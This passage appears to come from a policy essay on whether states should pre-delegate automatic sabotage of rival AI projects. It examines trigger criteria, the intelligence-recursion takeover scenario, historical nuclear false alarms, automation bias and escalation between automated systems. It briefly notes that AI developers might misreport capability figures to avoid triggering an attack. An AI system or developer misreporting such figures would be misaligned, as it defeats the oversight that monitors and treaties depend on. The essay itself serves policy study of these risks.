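Outsiders cannot easily check the index either. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that AI companies have no standard method for measuring this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic gave a less dramatic measure, saying that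 AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). An order set to trigger when AI led a quarter of the work might therefore have gone off while one set to trigger when research speed doubled did not.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction and carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's index use different definitions, so a foreign government could not use them to compare the two companies directly.

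Both companies also report on themselves. If reporting a certain figure could trigger an attack, they would have reason to rate their systems lower or stop publishing. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators might catch a false figure, but Beijing would have to trust people an American company had let in.

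Even a perfect measure would give warning very late. MIRI regards the deployment of AIs capable of recursion as a state's last chance to react. The same systems can write ordinary software one week and develop a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards.

### Testing what a model can do

*Superintelligence Strategy* also lists critical capabilities, including sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. A state could use a certain score on a test of one of these capabilities as the trigger. The threshold would be precise, but the developer would see the model's score first and could keep the model secret or not run the test at all.

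MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be. They can also make a finished model much more capable by training it further or connecting it to software tools. A model that scored well below the limit in March could exceed it in April without the long training run that a foreign intelligence service might be watching for.

A test also stops distinguishing a good model from a much better one once both reach the top of its scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public tests cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence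 from inside the companies.

### Counting chips

MIRI prefers lines that come earlier and are easier to monitor, such as the concentration of chips in data centres or the manufacture of advanced chips. Its researchers set out a draft treaty based on this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, and a joint technical body would monitor compliance.

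MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the treaty's main limits. Signatories would have to report any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations and would ban any that uses more than 10²⁴. They would also move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, would need roughly four years to exceed 10²⁴ operations and break the training ban.

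Coalition governments would look for the chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This is more practical than judging how autonomous a laboratory's research has become. But finding a cluster is not enough to establish whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to determine this.

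Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. At that rate, a developer could match it with a permitted run about fifteen months later. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction is much harder to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers may be able to do the research.

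The limits could not be used as the trigger for a threat made tomorrow. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, so the rival, and probably the state making the threat, would already have passed that threshold. A state acting alone could set its limit above the largest existing cluster. The rival would then know clearly what it must not build, but it could keep improving its algorithms on the chips it already had.

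Chip production offers an even earlier warning. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that TSMC uses, so monitors would have few places to watch. But an automatic attack on a chip factory might hit a third country that supplies many customers besides the rival, and it would leave existing chips intact. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep both to preserve the safe uses of AI, and they accept that a government breaking the treaty could then reach superintelligence sooner.

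### Inspectors, and who may respond

Expelling inspectors is a definite act with a date, so it is the easiest of the five triggers to write into an order. The closest precedent that Scher and colleagues cite is Iraq, which had to let United Nations inspectors oversee the destruction of its most dangerous weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Its failure to comply led to a bombing campaign seven years later, in 1998, and leaders had to judge how much obstruction was too much. They would still have had to make that judgment under an order that mentioned only expulsion.

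The draft treaty gives countries many opportunities to obstruct inspections. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, but the council decides by consensus and would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. A refusal might conceal a forbidden project or protect an unrelated military secret, and an order that treated every refusal as a trigger would set off the response in either case.

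A country could also leave the treaty lawfully by giving twelve months' notice. During that time, the other members could make sure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence, and leaders would have ample time to decide for themselves. An overnight expulsion would be more dangerous because the country would still have its chips.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let countries take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, if they have credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, countries must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues state this openly because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think that clear incentives strengthen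 it.

However, the draft treaty permits a response without requiring one. Each government would still decide whether the evidence was credible and whether to act, so a rival that doubted its will before the treaty would have much the same reason to doubt it afterwards. A president could trust a commander to interpret words like "credible" and "proportionate", but an automatic response would need measurable criteria instead.

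An earlier draft treaty, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to doing so. Its Article II has signatories assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. Its Article XII uses almost the same test of credible evidence as the later version. Together, they would let proof of a breach count as proof of intent. A machine could in principle act on that, since it would need only a count of chips or operations, but it would treat a university that had bought too many chips the same way as a government seeking world dominance.

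### How quickly a recursion might happen

MIRI reports that some people think a recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say the essay's author, David Abecassis, estimates days to weeks, though the essay gives no figure. They reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Abecassis is also an author of the draft treaty, and its 2026 conference version describes automated research producing far superhuman AI "in months or a few years". So the disagreement is partly about how seriously to take the fast case, which neither side can rule out.

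The difference matters a great deal to a state considering pre-delegation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its intelligence agencies need seven days to notice a recursion and four more to confirm it, its leaders would take three days to decide, and its attackers need two days to strike.

| Length of the recursion | Leaders decide (16 days in all) | Response settled beforehand (13 days in all) |
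|---|---|---|
| 180 days | In time | In time |
| 15 days | Too late | In time |
| 10 days | Too late | Too late |

Binding the response saves only the three days that leaders would spend deciding. With these figures, it changes the outcome only if the recursion lasts at least 13 days but less than 16. If spies were slower, that range would start later but still span three days. If a recursion takes months, leaders have time to decide, so the case for binding the response has to rest on doubts that they would carry out the threat.

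If a recursion takes days, a faster decision may still not be enough, because detection and confirmation use up most of that time. The state would gain more from an earlier trigger, which is MIRI's main recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, they would use inspections to support earlier red lines with wider margins.

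Whether the draft treaty's timetable is fast enough also depends on how long a recursion would take. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An inspection could then require another 24 hours after the council agrees to it. That is at least six days if the accused uses all its time, and longer if the council argues. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone. Scher and colleagues halved that and think even five days might be too long. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before they attack, which is reasonable if a recursion takes months but a lot to expect if it might take a week.

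### Vague lines in precise orders

Because these triggers are so poor, a state might prefer not to name one. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs exact lines fixed in advance. They point out that American generals have left unclear how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, but nobody has yet used one to bring down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

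Such cases make it plausible that a vague threat can deter, though rivals may have spared the power grid for other reasons. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. They expect governments to clarify their red lines through continuing talks and, if those fail, through small early attacks.

All of this depends on somebody interpreting the line as events unfold. The word "reasonable" works in law because a judge hears both sides and decides what it meant in that case. An officer ordered to attack when a rival's research becomes "unreasonably dangerous" would have to decide what that meant alone, before the harm had occurred. A standing order leaves the officer no such discretion. A president can grant it, but the rival would then have to guess how the officer would use it.

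With a machine, the vagueness disappears. Engineers could train a system to read intelligence reports and attack when it estimated the probability of a recursion at above 90 per cent. Somebody would have chosen that figure and the training examples, so the system would have an exact threshold even if outsiders could not predict when it would attack.

The state could be deliberately ambiguous by giving the machine a precise threshold, keeping it secret and telling the rival only that heavily automated research would bring a response. The rival might then stay well below the threshold, but it might also cross it unknowingly, because such a machine would give no warning as the rival got close. Human leaders who saw the rival approaching could warn it. To keep that advantage, the designers would have to build warnings or small early attacks into the system, each with its own trigger.

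### Staying just below the line

A rival can also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. MIRI expects AI's contribution to AI research to rise smoothly, so there would be no particular day on which a government could show that its rival had crossed the line. Delaney describes a country that expands its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, never giving its opponent a clear occasion to act.

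With a fixed trigger, the state making the threat can't excuse inaction by saying that this step is hardly bigger than the last one, and a machine would not be tempted to let one more step pass. But a rival can also see from a published limit exactly how far it can safely go. If the order uses the words "fully autonomous", a company can pay someone to approve each of its AIs' proposals after a few seconds' reading. If the order limits the size of each training run, the company can divide the work into several runs. The draft treaty makes such splitting harder by setting a lower limit, 10²³ operations, on the further training of an existing model. An order that limits training runs would also have to state whether separate runs count together.

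The state could leave a margin by setting the trigger well short of the danger. For example, it might respond when AIs lead half of a company's research, so that a rival that reached 49 per cent would still be some way from a recursion. But the wider the margin, the more innocent the work that would set off the attack, and leaders may be unwilling to switch on a system that punishes research they allow at home.

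The treaty's technical body could also revise the limit as methods improve, subject to the Executive Council's veto, and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days without the council's approval. A state acting alone would have no such body, and its leaders could raise the limit whenever the rival came near it. A rival that expected this would have little reason to stop. The leaders could give up that freedom by fixing a schedule in advance, such as a limit that falls each year to a third of its previous level, but no schedule can account for a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

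## Working out the cost of false alarms

Any monitor will sometimes signal that a rival has crossed the red line when it has not. Leaders can check a false alarm before they act, but an automatic response would attack a country that had complied. Nobody is known to have operated a monitor for forbidden AI research, so nobody knows how often one would fail. Missile warning systems have a long record of mistakes, including four especially well-known ones.

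### False warnings of nuclear attack

| Date | Cause | How long it lasted | What people knew that the system did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live American warning display | About eight minutes | Satellites and radars were detecting no launches |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip put the digit 2 into American messages that should have shown zero missiles | Minutes each time | The sensors again showed nothing unusual |
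| 26 September 1983 | A new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | About five minutes, until the duty officer judged it false | A real American attack would hardly begin with five missiles |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a submarine's missile | Minutes, during a flight of about 24 | Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews |

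The American errors came from NORAD, the joint command through which the United States and Canada watch for missile attacks. In November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, and according to the National Security Archive it took eight minutes to determine whether an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explains that the system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so officers in several places saw the same mistake on their own screens. The matching displays were not additional evidence of an attack, and the satellites and radars showed no sign of one.

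The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more dramatic account by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told Gates that he woke at three in the morning to a call reporting 250 missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when his assistant rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The details are doubtful, because Gates was repeating another man's recollection and the numbers don't match the 1,400 on the screens.

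In June 1980 the messages showed two missiles from submarines and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again, though the president's command aircraft stayed where it was. The Pentagon blamed a chip worth 46 cents. But Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. NORAD's commander also admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, so it was hard to know whether either fault had been repaired.

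The Soviet officer on duty in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alarm was false, although he later said he had been far from certain. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have reached the same view without him. In 1995 the warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to a launch.

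The public did not hear about some other alarms. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a report on 3 October 1979 that a submarine had fired a missile off the coast of Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had mistaken an object in space for a missile. Counting another on 28 May 1980, the released records show five false alerts in about 35 weeks, or one every seven weeks. That was probably an unusually bad period. Still, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

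Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the computers' output, left no chance of an irreversible mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too optimistic, because officers might have reacted differently if an alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that officers held an emergency conference over real Soviet launches in March 1980, because the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the faulty chip had failed that night, the sensor data would have shown less plainly that the alarm was false.

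These alarms ended harmlessly because somebody had independent information, or good reason for doubt, and was free to wait. An automatic response would remove that freedom, and a monitor for AI research might also lack independent information. People also learn whether a missile alarm was real within about half an hour, because any warheads would have arrived by then. Suspicions about the work inside a closed data centre might never be settled, particularly if an attack destroyed the evidence. The system's owners would then have no reliable count of its past errors from which to estimate how often it would make them in future.

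### How often an alarm would be true

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor produces a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of weeks. This is a far better record than NORAD's in those 35 weeks. If an error in one week makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.995⁵² = 0.23.

Suppose also that the rival has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the red line in any year, and that the monitor detects a crossing 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a true alarm is then 4.5 per cent, and the chance of any alarm is about 26 per cent. If an alarm sounds during the year, the chance that a real crossing caused one is therefore only about 17 per cent (4.5 divided by 26), so a machine that attacked at the first alarm would usually attack a rival that had complied.

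Now suppose an officer reviews each alarm before any response is carried out. He stops nine in ten false alarms but also mistakenly stops one in ten true ones.

| | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm getting through in a year | 23% | 2.6% |
| Chance that a real crossing gets through | 90% | 81% |
| Chance that an alarm that gets through is true | 17% | 62% |

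The review greatly reduces the danger, though it modestly increases the number of missed crossings. More than a third of the alarms that pass review are still false, so the officer's approval is far from proof that a crossing occurred.

The result also depends on how likely a crossing was to begin with. If the rival had an even chance of crossing the line that year, the same unreviewed alarm would be true 78 per cent of the time. Leaders who think a crossing is likely can therefore reasonably trust a monitor that other leaders would distrust, but if they overestimate the chance of a crossing, they will also overestimate the chance that an alarm is true.

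The result also depends on the assumption that weekly errors are independent. The two alarms of June 1980 had the same cause and came three days apart. If false alarms always came in such pairs, with the same average number, the chance of trouble in a year would be 12 per cent instead of 23 per cent. The reviewer's mistakes may also be connected with the machine's. If an officer has only the intelligence that misled the monitor, he is likely to be misled too, and would stop far fewer than nine false alarms in ten.

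### When holding back stops being safe

False alarms also weaken the threat itself, because the state may attack a rival that holds back. To add this to the earlier condition for deterrence, let *f* be the yearly chance of a mistaken attack. Holding back is then worth −*f*K instead of zero, and the threat deters the rival only when

*d* × *e* ≥ (G + *f*K) / (*a*G + K).

As before, G is the rival's gain from an undisturbed project, K is its loss from an attack, and *d*, *e* and *a* are the chances that the state detects the project, responds and succeeds in stopping it. With G = 90 and K = 60, we can compare the machine with a commander who reviews each alarm. Review lowers his *d* from 0.90 to 0.81. The rival expects him to attack four times out of five once he is satisfied that an alarm is real, so his *e* is 0.8.

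| | *d* × *e* | *f* | Threshold if the attack is sure to work | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine without review | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Commander who reviews | 0.65 | 0.026 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

If the attack is sure to work, both arrangements deter the rival. The machine does so by a wider margin, but in the example the extra margin brings the state no benefit, and the yearly risk of attacking a country that has done nothing wrong is nearly nine times as high.

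If the attack works only half the time, both the machine and the commander fail. The machine narrowly cleared a threshold of 0.86 when false alarms were left out. With them included, it would clear the threshold only if its yearly false-alarm rate were no more than about 4 per cent, or roughly one false alarm in 25 years. The commander makes few mistaken attacks, but he is too likely to miss a crossing or hold back after finding one. A state with unreliable sabotage therefore needs a response that almost always follows a real crossing and almost never happens without one.

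The commander clears the threshold only narrowly. If he stopped only half of the false alarms, *f* would rise to 12 per cent and his 0.65 would be just below the threshold. A rival may also look further ahead than one year. Over five years, the machine would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A rival choosing between a single bid for superintelligence now and five years of restraint would face a threshold of 0.89, and the machine would no longer deter it.

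The rival acts on its own estimate of *f*, so the state has to convince it that restraint is safe. The Carter administration handled this badly in 1979. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In a draft reply, the Pentagon called his message inaccurate and unacceptable and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that this was not satisfactory. Brezhnev was especially worried by press reports that senior American leaders did not know of the warning at the time. He evidently found it more reassuring for leaders to be involved than for a machine or a junior officer to handle the matter alone.

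A state that wants its threat believed would advertise that nobody can stop the automatic response. But it would also want to show that people check every alarm, so that rivals believe they will be safe if they hold back. It can partly do both by giving an officer the power to reject an alarm as false but not to spare a rival that really crossed the line. In practice, a rival would have trouble telling these powers apart, because an officer who was afraid of war could always claim to doubt the evidence.

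Promises about the future are harder still. Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims may change when its personnel do, which they call the type shift problem. It applies equally to a state that promises not to attack a compliant rival. The next president could lower the threshold for an attack, and research that the previous government tolerated would then provoke one.

### Which signals a state should commit to answering

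A monitor would collect many kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) works out which evidence a state should respond to if it can commit itself in advance. Its model, designed with cyberattacks in mind, has several possible attackers and one defender, who sees only an uncertain signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The signal can be a false alarm, miss an attack, or point to the wrong culprit. With a single possible attacker, the model also fits a state watching one rival for a forbidden AI project.

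An attacker in this model weighs his gain from attacking against how much attacking raises his chance of retaliation. If he would suffer retaliation half the time whether or not he attacked, the threat would have no effect on him. The same reasoning explains why *f* raised the threshold above and why fewer false alarms always improve deterrence in the model. When false alarms are rarer, each alarm is more convincing, so the defender is readier to act on it, and attacking raises the chance of retaliation by more.

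Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance deters every attacker at least as well as one who cannot. She commits to retaliating more often than she otherwise would after at least some signals, but may do best to retaliate less often after others. In one of their examples, an ambiguous signal appears a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack, and a strong signal appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise. The last three rows of this table follow from those figures.

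| | Defender decides afterwards | Defender commits beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliating after the ambiguous signal | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of retaliating after the strong signal | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of retaliation if there was an attack | 42% | 38% |
| Chance of retaliation if there was none | 25% | 13% |
| Difference between the two | 17 points | 25 points |

The committed defender retaliates against fewer attacks but deters more of them, because she has halved the chance that someone who doesn't attack will face retaliation anyway. Attacking her raises the chance of retaliation by 25 percentage points, which is just enough to deter the less eager attackers in the example, whereas an increase of 17 points would not deter them.

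The uncommitted defender retaliates after the ambiguous signal because attacks are frequent. When she sees it, there is an even chance that an attack has happened, which is enough for half of the defenders in the example to retaliate. But the signal is equally likely whether or not there has been an attack, so retaliating after it does not deter attacks. Once commitment has made attacks rarer, the signal is also more likely to be a false alarm.

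A standing order to sabotage AI projects should therefore forbid acting on weak evidence as firmly as it requires acting on strong evidence. For example, a rise in a data centre's electricity use should not be a trigger if new customers would explain it equally well. A whistleblower's internal records showing AIs designing their successors without supervision would be much stronger evidence. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an earlier essay by the same three researchers, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not.

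Better intelligence can make an attack more likely when a state has not committed itself to a response. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an apparent attack lacks the code, they now suspect a false alarm and hesitate. In a numerical example by Baliga and colleagues, this raises the chance of an attack from 25 to 33 per cent. A state with a binding order could avoid this by responding as it did before, whether or not the code was there.

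Giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. If she is unsure of the evidence, she may use the milder option where she would otherwise have used a harsher one, so attackers have less to fear. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, though Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some objections, such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons. Responding to weak evidence with light sabotage of an AI project would limit the damage from mistakes, but a rival might conclude that it would never face anything worse.

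The model assumes that the defender would be willing to retaliate if she were certain who had attacked her. Critics of MAIM doubt this, so the results are more useful for choosing what to write in an order than for judging whether anyone would carry it out.

### Whether a reviewer would catch the error

The officer in the example stops nine false alarms in ten. Real officers may stop fewer, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a test for this bias in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains American army officers. It compares them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

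Participants judged from the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they counted only the trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI.

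Officers who let through 8.3 per cent of false alarms would do slightly better than the reviewer in the example. But the cadets in the experiment had an easier job than officers would. They could check the wrong advice against a picture, whereas someone reviewing an alarm about a foreign laboratory may have nothing comparable to look at. The cadets had also formed their own opinion before seeing the machine's advice, while an officer woken by an alarm would see it first.

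The advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a serious warning system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). A government would certainly test a system that could start an attack, and would tell its officers that it had been tested, which might make them less likely to notice the rare occasion when it was wrong.

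Reviewers can also dismiss true alarms. In the first example, an officer who rejected every alarm without reading it would be right about five times in six. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and members of the public in 45.1 per cent. If officers stopped the same share of true alarms as the cadets, *d* would fall to 0.50 and the threat would fail even if the commander were certain to attack.

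But that figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. It counts people who did not change their answer, and its total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if it included every easier trial with AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may have come from cadets who already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own judgement.

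They do give a real case of a crew overruling a correct machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Keeping a person in the decision therefore introduces some errors as well as preventing others.

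The best safeguard is probably to give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the monitor, as radars and satellites provided during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. For AI sabotage, that evidence could come from a second intelligence service that uses different sources and forms its own view before learning of the alarm. This would take longer than checking a radar screen, but there would be time for it if an intelligence recursion lasts months.

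### Signals that somebody has faked

The false alarms described so far have been accidents. Others could come from people who want to trigger the response, or who want someone else to be punished for their attack. American officials say Russian military intelligence attacked the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses to cast suspicion on North Korea. According to the US National Security Agency, Russian hackers also used Iranian tools in the Middle East to hide their origin.

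Investigators can blame the wrong country even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In 1998 the Pentagon discovered intruders in military networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The Pentagon sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Some American experts have since proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack that originates on their territory. An automatic version of that rule would have punished the United Arab Emirates for what the teenagers did.

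In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker choosing a country to imitate prefers, other things being equal, one that is already aggressive, one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, or one that is easy to copy. The defender finds evidence against such a country convincing and doesn't look for another culprit. The United States and China would be obvious choices in an AI race, since each already expects the other to seek dominance and both run large, visible projects.

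A third country that feared both the United States and China might plant evidence of a recursion in a Chinese data centre, hoping that an American system would attack it. A faction within the threatening government could do the same if it wanted the attack and the president did not. To detect the forgery, a reviewer would have to ask who gained from the alarm, which a machine that checked only whether the data met a condition could not do.

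The rival might also set off the response on purpose by filling an unimportant site with the signs that the monitor is set to detect. If the response was a cyberattack, the attackers would use up their hidden access on a decoy, and the rival's engineers could study the code and protect the real project. The rival could then claim to be the victim of unprovoked aggression. It could also stage harmless false alarms until the other state raised its threshold or switched the system off. All this is easier if the other state has published its trigger, which it may have done to make the threat credible.

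A country or developer can also hide a real project behind somebody else. Suppose a state watches several countries for forbidden research, and one of them becomes more likely to attempt it. In the model, any ambiguous signal then casts more suspicion on that country, so the others run less risk and attempt the research more often too. A developer can also rent computers abroad or work through a foreign company, so the state may know where the machines are but not whose project they are running.

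More sensors do not necessarily solve this. In another example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but many of the newly detected attacks look like Saudi ones. Iran can no longer trust the evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against the Saudis, who then attack more often. The additional Saudi attacks make the evidence against Israel doubtful as well. Iran ends up retaliating against nobody, and both countries attack whenever they can. An order requiring a response despite such evidence would restore the threat only by routinely causing attacks on the wrong country.

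Deliberate fakes also make the false-alarm calculation less reliable. Faulty chips and misread data may cause false alarms at a rate of 0.5 per cent a week, but a forger can choose when to act and try again after each failure. If the machine attacks without review, *f* could then come close to 1. In the example where sabotage is sure to work, the machine stops deterring once *f* passes about 0.7, because a rival that expects to be attacked anyway does better to go ahead with its project.

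## Limiting escalation once the response begins

The designers of an automatic response have to foresee how the rival will react to the attack as well as what should trigger it, because the system does only what they specified in advance. A government that orders an attack itself can watch the result before deciding what to do next.

### From the first act to the reply

Suppose a monitor reports an intelligence recursion in a rival's data centre, and an automatic system starts to corrupt the training run. The rival's engineers see the model performing worse and may blame an ordinary bug. If they find the malicious code, they know they have been attacked, but not who did it, whether a person or a machine started it, or whether it is the beginning of a war.

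MAIM's escalation would continue from there. Nobody has carried out such an attack, so the replies in this table are guesses.

| Step | What the rival sees | A likely reply | How the two sides could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Poor results or unfamiliar code | Restore a saved copy, search the network, perhaps sabotage a suspect in return | The attacker withdraws, or the rival pauses its project without saying why |
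| Overt cyberattack | A data centre out of service and a known attacker | A cyberattack on the attacker's own AI projects | The attacker offers to restore service in return for inspections |
| Physical attack on a data centre | Explosions and probably deaths on its own soil | Strikes on the attacker's bases or data centres | A ceasefire, which public anger would make difficult |
| Attacks on unrelated targets | A general war | Mobilization and perhaps a nuclear alert | Negotiation between leaders |

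Escalation is easiest to stop after covert sabotage, when few people know about the attack and nobody has died. But the rival also understands the least about what is happening at this stage. The attacker could immediately tell the rival the purpose of the attack and what would end it, but the rival's engineers would then know what to look for.

A cyberattack leaves leaders some time to call it off, unlike a missile that has already landed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents to take over a well-protected simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and the older GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The network had no human defenders, so a real attack might well take longer. A leader with the power to recall such an attack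 would have most of a day to do so.

### Apologies, corrections and offers

Ten hours into the attack, the rival's leader might call to apologize and say he has stopped the project. He might instead say that the monitor was wrong and the computers were forecasting the weather, or offer to let inspectors in. A president could pause the attack while officials checked, but a fixed response would continue because it isn't designed to take a phone call into account.

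The designers could add a stopping rule, such as ending the attack when the site's electricity use falls below a certain level. This has the same weakness as a trigger, since the rival could close that site and continue elsewhere. A rule that responds to the rival's offers would be even harder to design. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. If the rival made that promise believable during the crisis, much of the reason for attacking would disappear, but no sensor would detect the change.

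The attacker's own analysts may also discover that the alarm was false. If the system has no override, their only option is to help the rival defend itself by telling it which code to remove. That would give up the hidden access the threat depended on.

Ignoring apologies helps deter a rival before the crisis, because a rival that expects forgiveness can cross the red line and apologize only if caught. But if the attack will continue whatever the rival does, the rival has no reason to shut the project down and may hurry to finish it. A partial solution is to stop the attack in return for actions that are hard to fake, such as handing over chips to a third country. The designers would have to choose those actions in advance and tell the rival about them.

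### When both states have bound themselves

Suppose state A has an automatic system for sabotaging AI projects, and state B has one that retaliates for sabotage. A false alarm makes A's system attack. B's system then detects a real attack and retaliates, which may trigger another response from A. After the initial error, both systems are working as intended, so better sensors would not end the exchange.

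Two automatic response systems are much more dangerous than one, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that state A has already made the first attack, and that a state answers each attack with probability 0.9 if its response is automatic and 0.45 if its leaders decide. Both probabilities are invented.

| Who answers automatically | Average number of attacks, including the first | Chance of at least four attacks |
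|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 1.8 | 9% |
| Only A | 2.4 | 18% |
| Only B | 3.2 | 36% |
| Both states | 10 | 73% |

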